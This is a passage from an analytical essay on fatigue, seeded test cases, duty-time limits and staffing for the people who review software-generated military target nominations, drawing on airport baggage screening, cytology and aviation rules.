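The largest study of such scores, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, used nearly 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. Its authors wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a lucky one. *Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. If r is the reliability of a test, making the test k times as long raises it to

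kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. According to the formula, 200 images would give 0.82 and 400 would give 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual.

Screeners' scores on the false images also predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of the 1,184 attempts, and the odds of a catch rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. Screeners did better on the false images than in the covert tests, though, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real bombs.

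One reason is that some test images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 of them, and 34 percent showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying openly in a tray. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws. A follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), suggests that the effect is small. Badly aligned objects were easier to spot, but without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

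Familiarity with the images may matter more. At the airport in the four-year study, scores rose until many screeners were near the maximum, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The data cannot show whether the screeners got better at screening or memorised the library of about a thousand images.

Test images have been useful for studying time on task because they help distinguish a change in habit from a loss of performance. In the 2023 field study, screeners sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, whatever the pace, but they missed more test images only when the pace was high. The rejection rate alone would not have shown in which sessions detection got worse. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which the hit rate fell from 94 to 87 percent within half an hour when screeners handled more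 than 5.4 images a minute, but stayed level at a slower pace.

The airport systems have one serious gap. They record hits and misses on the false threats but no usable false-alarm rate, since many rejected bags really do contain something forbidden, such as a large bottle of water. The scores therefore cannot show whether someone with more hits sees better or just rejects more bags. A targeting system should plant sound nominations as well as unsound ones. A probit regression on the seeded cases then gives both quantities directly:

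z(chance of rejection) = a + d′ × (1 if the seeded case is unsound, 0 if it is sound)

The constant a is z(F), and the criterion c equals −a − d′/2. Adding hours on shift to the model, along with the product of hours and the last term, shows whether c or d′ changes during the day.

### False nominations in a target queue

The obvious risk is that someone attacks a false target. If a unit makes 1,000 decisions an hour, 3 percent of the nominations are unsound seeds and reviewers approve a fifth of those, then six false targets an hour will pass review. A safeguard must stop every one of them before it reaches the unit that fires, and that transfer now reportedly takes less than a minute. The safeguard must also never stop a real target by mistake. Seeds should carry locations that no weapon will accept, and they should never attach an invented accusation to a real family's house. They should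 also stay out of the intelligence files, where a copy could return months later as a genuine nomination, and out of the software's training data.

Reviewers may also behave differently once they know about the tests. One who thinks a strange nomination is "probably a seed" may treat a real person as an exercise. Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback may lead screeners to assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no test image. A worse version of this error could occur in targeting, where a reviewer rejects a doubtful nomination, learns that it was not a test, and concludes that the software was right. It would be safer to give the result after the shift and to let the rejection stand until a second person has reviewed the nomination.

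Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Suppose 1 percent of real nominations are unsound and the headquarters adds three unsound seeds to every hundred. If d′ is 2 and the two errors are equally bad, the share of unsound nominations that a reviewer should catch rises from 10 to 27 percent, by the formula for the best criterion. Scores from a seeded queue would therefore overstate the share that reviewers catch in an unseeded one. The higher catch rate may be a reason to seed permanently. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulated surveillance task in which people missed about 45 percent of threats when there were only two in two hours, and 25 percent when threats were more frequent. But seeding would also make reviewers wrongly reject more sound nominations, and at 45 seconds each,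 three seeds would add more than two minutes to a batch of 100, which could matter when real launchers are moving.

The airport's screeners knew that test images were used to monitor them. In fairness, reviewers should also know that they are being tested, though not which cases are tests. Punishing someone for a few misses would be unjust, because a reliable score takes many tests. The airport needed an average of 214 test images per person for a reliability of 0.8. If seeds make up 3 percent of the queue, a reviewer would have to go through about 7,100 nominations to see that many, which would take about 89 hours at 80 an hour.

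Seeds also work only where there is a right answer, as when a planner disguises a farm vehicle as a launcher or attaches the wrong coordinates to a file. No one can certify the right answer to a proportionality case except at the extremes, so a unit could score very well on its seeds and still judge civilian harm badly.

### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose an analyst wants to detect a rise in the approval rate from 90 percent early in a shift to 93 percent late in it. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the number of decisions needed in each group is

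n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.93, the term in brackets is 0.090 + 0.065 = 0.155, and n is about 1,350. At 80 decisions an hour, reaching that number in each group takes about 17 hours of early work and 17 hours of late work.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by one person resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of decisions each reviewer contributes and the ICC, or *intracluster correlation*, measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues assumed an ICC of 0.002 within batches of mammograms. At that value, with 50 decisions per reviewer, each group needs about 1,490 decisions. If the ICC were 0.1, roughly the share of variation in hits that came from differences between the airport screeners, each group would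 need about 8,000 decisions from 160 reviewers. Most of this increase disappears if the same people supply both the early and the late decisions, which is a strong reason to compare reviewers with themselves.

| Effect to detect | Decisions needed, before any correction for clustering |
|---|---|
| Approval rate rises from 90% to 93% | 1,350 early and 1,350 late |
| Reviewers catch 60% of unsound seeds instead of 80% | 79 seeds early and 79 late |
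| Reviewers catch 70% of unsound seeds instead of 80% | 290 seeds early and 290 late |
| Approval is 3.3 points less likely after an approval | 7,200 in all |

When seeds make up 3 percent of the queue, the 79 seeds in the table require about 2,600 nominations, and the 290 seeds require about 9,700. Rare outcomes require even larger samples. The mammogram trial needed more than a million women because its planners hoped to detect a rise from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers per thousand.

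One busy headquarters could reach most of the figures in the table within weeks. An analyst who tries every field in the log will find a significant result by chance, so analysts should choose their tests before anyone opens the data.

### Without the right answers

Even a very large log may not show whether reviewers got worse. If the approval rate rises from 90 to 93 percent, reviewers may have become careless or the software may have improved. The rise in Anthropic's figure for permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way. Logging more decisions would give a more precise estimate of the three-point increase, but it would not show which explanation is true.

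Later findings about targets are of limited help because they come mostly from nominations that reviewers approved and forces then attacked, and the attack may destroy the evidence. Hardly anyone investigates rejected nominations, so the log will seldom show how many of them were sound. Later findings can also include facts that the reviewer could not have known. If a building turns out to have been a clinic but nothing in the file could have shown it, the nomination was not unsound in the sense used here, and approving it was a reasonable mistake. An independent panel with more time could judge a random sample of approved and rejected files on the information available at the time, though its members might share the reviewers' blind spots.

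If the software shuffles the queue at random, early and late nominations are equally strong cases, apart from chance. If reviewers then approve 90 percent of the early ones and 93 percent of the late ones, at least three nominations in every hundred would have got a different answer in the other position. Where a nomination has a right answer, one of those two answers is wrong. The log doesn't show whether reviewers make the mistake early, by rejecting a real launcher, or late, by approving a strike on a farm truck.

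## Limits on duty time, rotation and batch size

An armed force can limit reviewers' workload before it has a perfect log. Regulators already limit the hours of pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant staff, the time baggage screeners spend at a screen without a break, and the number of slides a laboratory worker may examine in a day. These limits address different problems, and the evidence for some of the numbers is thin.

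### What other jobs limit

Duty limits for American airline pilots depend on the time of day and, unusually, on the number of tasks. *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, allows a pilot who starts between 7 am and noon up to 14 hours on duty with one or two flights, but only 11.5 with seven or more. A pilot who starts between midnight and 4 am is limited to nine hours, even with only one flight. The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* also limits pilots to 100 hours of flying in 28 days and 1,000 in a year.

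The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits its air traffic controllers to 10 hours of controlling traffic per shift, with at least 10 hours off between shifts. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* says only that breaks should be "of a reasonable duration". Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021), controllers should take a 30-minute break after at most two hours, or after 90 minutes on some early shifts. When traffic is light and irregular, they may work for up to four hours but then need a longer break.

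eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* limits nuclear plant staff in the United States to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. Staff must normally have at least 10 hours off between shifts, and plants must either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average working week to no more than 54 hours.

Under European rules on hold baggage, screeners should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then view none for at least 10 minutes. This applies only when images arrive without a pause.

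The clearest limit on how many cases a person may review comes from cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope, mostly to find early signs of cervical cancer. In the United States, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Roberson (2012), in a presentation to a federal advisory committee, quotes the rule's warning that the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". A supervisor must also set a limit for each worker, based on that worker's performance, and reconsider it every six months.

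Published American military rules resemble the ones for pilots. The U.S. Air Force (2024) limits the crews of its control and reporting centres to a 14-hour duty period, with a separate maximum for hours at their posts. These crews track aircraft on radar and help identify hostile ones for others to attack, so their work is closer to target review than a pilot's is. Air Combat Command's *Cybercrew Operations and Procedures* (2025) limits cyber crews to a 12-hour duty period after 10 hours of rest. A squadron commander can extend the duty period to 14 hours, and a group commander can extend it further. Training Air Wing Six's *Aircrew Rest/Scheduling Requirements* limits instructors at a Navy flight school to a 12-hour day, but their squadron commander may extend this to 18 hours.

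| Job | Hours on duty | Time without a break | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | 9 to 14, by start time and number of flights | — | More flights shorten the day |
| US air traffic controllers | 10 controlling traffic | "Reasonable" breaks | — |
| UK air traffic controllers | 10 | 2 hours, then 30 minutes off | — |
| US nuclear plant staff | 16 in 24 hours, 72 in 7 days | — | — |
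| European hold-baggage screeners | — | 20 minutes, then 10 off | — |
| US cytology staff | — | — | 100 slides in 24 hours |
| US Air Force control crews | 14, with a lower limit at the post | Short relief for meals | — |
| US Air Force cyber crews | 12, or more with approval | — | — |

None of these military rules limits how many decisions a person makes. A reviewer working at 80 targets an hour, the American officer's estimate, could pass 960 in a 12-hour duty period without breaking the cyber crews' rule. American targeting doctrine doesn't prevent this either. It specifies who must check a target and who may approve it, but one person can hold either role for any number of targets.

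### Where the numbers came from

The 100-slide limit began with a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed through cervical smears. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty says officials decided on the original figures "without any scientific backing".

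Moriarty still thinks the limits worked. Before 1988, she says, laboratories paid some staff by the slide or gave them quotas of more than 200 a day. She credits workload limits as one of the key reasons for the improvement since then, along with checks on old slides and on rates of abnormal results. Those changes came together, so nobody can say how much the limit itself contributed. She thinks the proficiency tests that came with the law have mainly made people better at taking the test. Relying on seeded cases alone could have a similar result.

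Later studies did find that smear tests detect less as each worker reads more slides. Moriarty concludes that a laboratory should first choose the detection rate it wants, then find the workload that achieves it. If the goal is 95 percent detection and 40 slides a day achieves that, she says, the limit should be 40. A targeting headquarters with enough seeded cases could set its own limit the same way, which would be better than borrowing the number 100 from a different job.

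The most useful part of the cytology rule may be that it lowers the limit for shorter days. Someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50 slides, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. California allows 80 a day. A formula in proposals from the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, also starts from 80 for gynecologic slides, or six minutes each, and counts only the time spent examining slides. Under a rule like this, workers gain nothing by hurrying. If a headquarters limited the number of nominations per shift without adjusting for time, a reviewer could still clear the whole batch in the first hour.

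Cytology has also had to deal with machines that choose what a person looks at. Devices approved from 2003 onwards select the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and regulators first set higher limits for them, of 200 slides a day for one device and 170 for another. Paxton reports how the agencies later agreed to count the work. A slide counts as half if the worker looks only at the selected parts and sees nothing wrong. If the worker sees something and examines the whole slide, it counts as one and a half. When a share f of slides needs the full examination, a worker with a limit of 100 can therefore handle

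100 / (0.5 + f)

slides a day, or 200 if none needs it and 143 if one in five does.

In target review, this would mean counting half a unit of work for confirming a clear label and one and a half for opening the rest of the file. A reviewer who looked harder would finish fewer nominations, but headquarters would credit them with the same amount of work. If commanders kept counting nominations instead, that reviewer would look slow.

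Roberson objected that the limit of 100 predated automated screening, and wanted room for new technology. An article in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, argued that the limits for assisted screening were too high. It said that accuracy depends directly on time spent at the slide, so working faster cancels out any detection the machine adds. Both sides would presumably have accepted a limit based on measured detection.

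Maximum workloads also tend to become standard workloads. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, estimated that laboratories set the limit at the legal maximum for 95 to 99 percent of their staff, despite the requirement to judge each person's performance. He had never found a laboratory that had noticed its own staff exceeding the limit, because someone had to work it out with a calculator. Targeting software already times every click, so it could do that calculation automatically.

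The nuclear limits come, with small changes, from 1982 guidelines, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The 20-minute limit for baggage screeners may be stricter than necessary. CASRA (2023), a Swiss security research centre, concluded from a field test that 30 to 40 minutes was feasible if screeners could stop when their concentration faded. Screeners' detection declined only at a high pace, so the right stint for a reviewer probably depends on how fast nominations arrive. Twenty minutes looks cautious at 45 seconds per nomination, but it may not be for someone watching live video for a child who might appear for two seconds.

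### Sleep, nights and long weeks

Researchers disagree about whether making many decisions wears people down, but there is reason to limit hours either way, because a reviewer who has been awake all night is in poor condition to judge even the first nomination of the morning.

*ATM Shift Management*, a guide to rosters for air traffic staff, summarises a study in which the risk of impairment was highest on the night shift and kept rising until the seventh consecutive shift. The guide doesn't say how large these effects were. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers, cites European research in which controllers' reaction times gradually worsened when they averaged 40 hours a week. IFATCA has an interest in this finding because it wants a 32-hour week for its members, but the direction of the effect is what one would expect.

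In April 2024, after a panel of scientists had examined air traffic controllers' fatigue, the FAA (2024) ordered at least 10 hours off between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift. The panel favored the longer rest because the body clock may keep a controller who finishes work at noon from sleeping in the afternoon. AVweb's *FAA announces revised air traffic controller rest guidelines* reported the union's objection that longer rest without enough staff would mean more overtime and so more fatigue.

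The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the 12-hour rest before midnight shifts for all of 2026 but kept the 12-hour rest after them. The union's president, Daniels (2025), told members in *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* that the union and the FAA had agreed to this because of staffing levels. The science had not changed. A targeting staff in the second week of a war will find it harder to keep such a rule than a peacetime agency that didn't have enough people to do so.

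Nearly all the rules have exceptions for busy periods, when people are most likely to be tired. Nuclear plants may suspend the days-off rules for most staff during the first 60 days of a shutdown. In June 2026 the NRC proposed wider changes to its fitness-for-duty rules. The law firm Pillsbury says the proposal would let plants use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside events trapped staff on site.

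The nuclear rules make it hard to grant an individual exception casually. Under eCFR's section on waivers, the plant must assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and write down why it was necessary. Air Combat Command goes further in one respect by requiring the lead crew member to shorten the duty, find other people or end the mission if fatigue endangers it, even within the authorised hours. Giving the head of a targeting cell a similar power would cover reviewers who are within the limit but plainly can't concentrate.

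Napping may help on long nights. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), in force since August, bans sleeping only in the areas where controllers handle aircraft. The old ban applied at any time while a controller had assigned duties. Two years earlier, the agency and the union had agreed to develop longer rest breaks in which controllers may nap, if staffing and traffic allow. *ATM Shift Management* adds that people need time to recover from grogginess after a nap, so a headquarters shouldn't ask a reviewer for an approval right after waking them.

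### What breaks do, and what they cost

Short breaks and a night's sleep have different effects. Short breaks restore attention during a long watch, as Mackworth found with half-hour rests, and weaken the influence of the previous case. An hour between interviews roughly halved the contrast effect among the German grant evaluators, but reviewers with a full queue will seldom get an hour between cases.

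Among the Scottish nurses, the rise of 5.5 percent per call multiplies the odds of passing a caller on by 1.7 over ten calls, and a break after the fifth would hold that to 1.3. These figures can't be used to set a limit for target review, because each call took the nurses several minutes and nobody knows whether the number of calls or the time spent on them mattered. If a reviewer's odds of approval rose by 5.5 percent with every nomination, at 80 nominations an hour they would be an implausible 72 times higher after one hour.

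*ATM Shift Management* suggests a 20-minute break after two hours of work that demands high vigilance, based on ten minutes plus five for every hour worked. The British guidance recommends 30 minutes.

Every rotation also creates a handover. A post that rotates every 20 minutes has 72 handovers a day, compared with 12 for one that rotates every two hours. If each handover takes three minutes, the extra ones take up three hours a day. The incoming reviewer may also miss something the outgoing one knew, such as that the truck in the picture was parked beside a school an hour ago. This is less of a problem with separate nominations than with a continuous video feed, because the outgoing reviewer can finish the open case and leave the next one untouched. Regulators seem to want handovers to be unhurried. Nuclear plants may exclude handovers between shifts from the hours they count, and British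 controllers may exclude up to 15 minutes before a shift.

Time limits can also make the last few decisions worse. A reviewer with two minutes left and a difficult nomination on the screen can approve it quickly or leave it for somebody else. Reviewers who put off long cases, as Glöckner's simulated judge did, would leave the hardest nominations together for the next person. Letting reviewers finish the case they have started, however long it takes, removes most of the reason to rush.

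Rigid limits also have drawbacks. According to the Federal Register (2011), the nuclear industry's trade body complained that the rules on days off impeded "many safety-beneficial practices at plant sites". The complaint is believable, although the industry had other reasons to want fewer rules. When the only analyst who knows a district reaches the limit, a rested replacement may do worse than that analyst would have.

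### Changing the order and adding a second reviewer

Breaks and limits do not change the order of nominations in the queue. When a nomination with an absurd error comes just before one with a subtler error, the contrast can make the second look sound. Two reviewers who read the batch in the same order may both miss the subtler error.

If the second reviewer takes a batch of 100 in a separate random order, the chance that the subtle error again comes immediately after the absurd one is 1 in 100. Reversing the order does slightly better, because each nomination then follows the one that used to come after it. The second reviewer will still make contrast errors, but on different nominations, as happened with the grant evaluators' independent ratings. Changing the order therefore helps only if someone re-examines the cases on which the two reviewers disagree. In the breast-screening trial, reading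 in opposite orders did not increase the number of cancers detected, so a headquarters shouldn't expect reordering to do much about fatigue.

Limits on duty time, rotation and batch size do not correct a reviewer's threshold for rejecting nominations if it has risen because unsound ones are rare. Even rested reviewers with plenty of time will learn that most nominations are sound. In the earlier table, the reviewer who weighed wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally caught 46 percent of the unsound nominations when they made up a tenth of the batch. If a second reviewer with the same threshold read the whole batch separately, the two would catch 71 percent, provided their errors were independent and either could reject a nomination.

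Showing the second reviewer only what the first approved would save time, and many headquarters would be tempted to do it, but it lowers the share of unsound nominations that the two catch together to 65 percent. Unsound nominations are rarer among those the first reviewer approved, about 6 in 100, and a second reviewer who adjusts to that rate will catch only about a third of them. A commander who approves what an analyst has already passed is in the same position, even without trusting the analyst too much. To change the reviewers' criterion itself, a headquarters would have to change the relative consequences of missed errors and false alarms, or make unsound nominations more common, for example by adding seeded cases.

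### Staffing a thousand nominations a day

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations a day and wants someone to spend 10 minutes on each. That takes 167 reviewer-hours. If each reviewer spends four hours of a shift reviewing, the headquarters needs 42 people. At 45 seconds per nomination, the work takes 12.5 hours, which four people could share.

Four hours of viewing in an eight-hour shift is a cautious figure. The baggage rule would allow up to five hours and 20 minutes, and the British guidance for controllers about six hours and 25 minutes. The lower figure leaves time for briefings and handovers, with some slack.

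People also have days off. The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives a formula for the number of staff a unit must employ:

C = N × D / (365 − R)

N is the number of people needed each day, D is the number of days the unit operates in a year, and R is the number of days each person is unavailable. If R is 120 days for rest and leave, as in the authority's example, a unit that works every day needs about 1.5N people in total.

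| How the headquarters reviews 1,000 nominations | Reviewer-hours | People each day | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds each | 12.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 45 seconds for 900, 10 minutes for 100 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| 4.8 minutes each, the cytology pace | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 minutes each | 167 | 42 | 63 |
| 10 minutes each, by two people | 333 | 84 | 126 |

In the second row, a tenth of the nominations get a proper review with only three more people a day. The benefit depends on who picks those 100. If the software picks them by its own confidence score, the errors it is most confident about will be among the other 900.

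Average workloads also don't show bursts. If half the day's nominations arrive within two hours and can't wait, spending 10 minutes on each would require all 42 people to be at their screens at once. Employing 63 people would reverse part of the staff reduction the American army achieved with its 20-person cell, but 63 is still far fewer than the 2,000 of 2003.

### Delay, or fewer nominations

Officers will object to any fixed minimum review time per case because the delay can lead to deaths. A launcher that fires while its nomination waits in a queue may kill the people the strike was meant to protect, and a target that drives away may not be found again. This objection is serious, but it applies best to the few nominations that are urgent, and much less to a parked truck or a building that has been on a list for days.

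For the rest, the headquarters can reduce the number of nominations instead of the time spent on each. Twenty reviewers with four hours each could give 480 nominations 10 minutes apiece. Suppose the headquarters raises the software's threshold until 480 of the 1,000 remain, and that this keeps half of the 900 sound nominations but only 30 of the 100 unsound ones. With the same reviewer as before, the results would be:

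| | 1,000 nominations | 480 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Share unsound | 10% | 6% |
| Unsound nominations caught | 46% | 36% |
| Unsound nominations approved | 54 | 19 |
| Sound nominations approved | 884 | 446 |

The reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, because errors have become rarer, but they approve far fewer errors in total. The extra time might also improve their sensitivity, which the table leaves out. As the last row shows, the force gives up about half its real targets. An officer who thinks each of those targets threatens soldiers or civilians may find that unacceptable, while someone who doubts that the force needed 884 strikes in a day will see that loss differently. Adding reviewers won't settle their disagreement, which is about how much to attack.

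The law of war is relevant to these limits but sets no numerical ones. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but the duty to take feasible precautions is widely accepted as binding on every state. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

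A short check can therefore be lawful when a launcher is about to fire. It is harder to defend for a planned target if the only reason for haste is that the headquarters accepted more nominations than its staff could review. The treaty places the duty on planners as well as on the person who approves the target, so a commander who sets the caseload arguably decides in advance how much verification will be feasible. The counter-argument is that a force always has limited staff, and the law doesn't oblige it to hire more or to leave good software switched off. Both readings of "feasible" seem reasonable.

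The rule about doubt protects a civilian only if the reviewer notices something doubtful. A reviewer on the four-hundredth nomination of a shift may see nothing wrong with a file that would have worried them early in the shift, and so approve it in good faith.

The Air Force requires its control crews to log any extended duty period, with the reasons and the name of the officer who authorised it. If targeting staffs also logged how many nominations each reviewer had handled and how long each review took, an investigator could test a commander's claim that there had been no time for a longer review.
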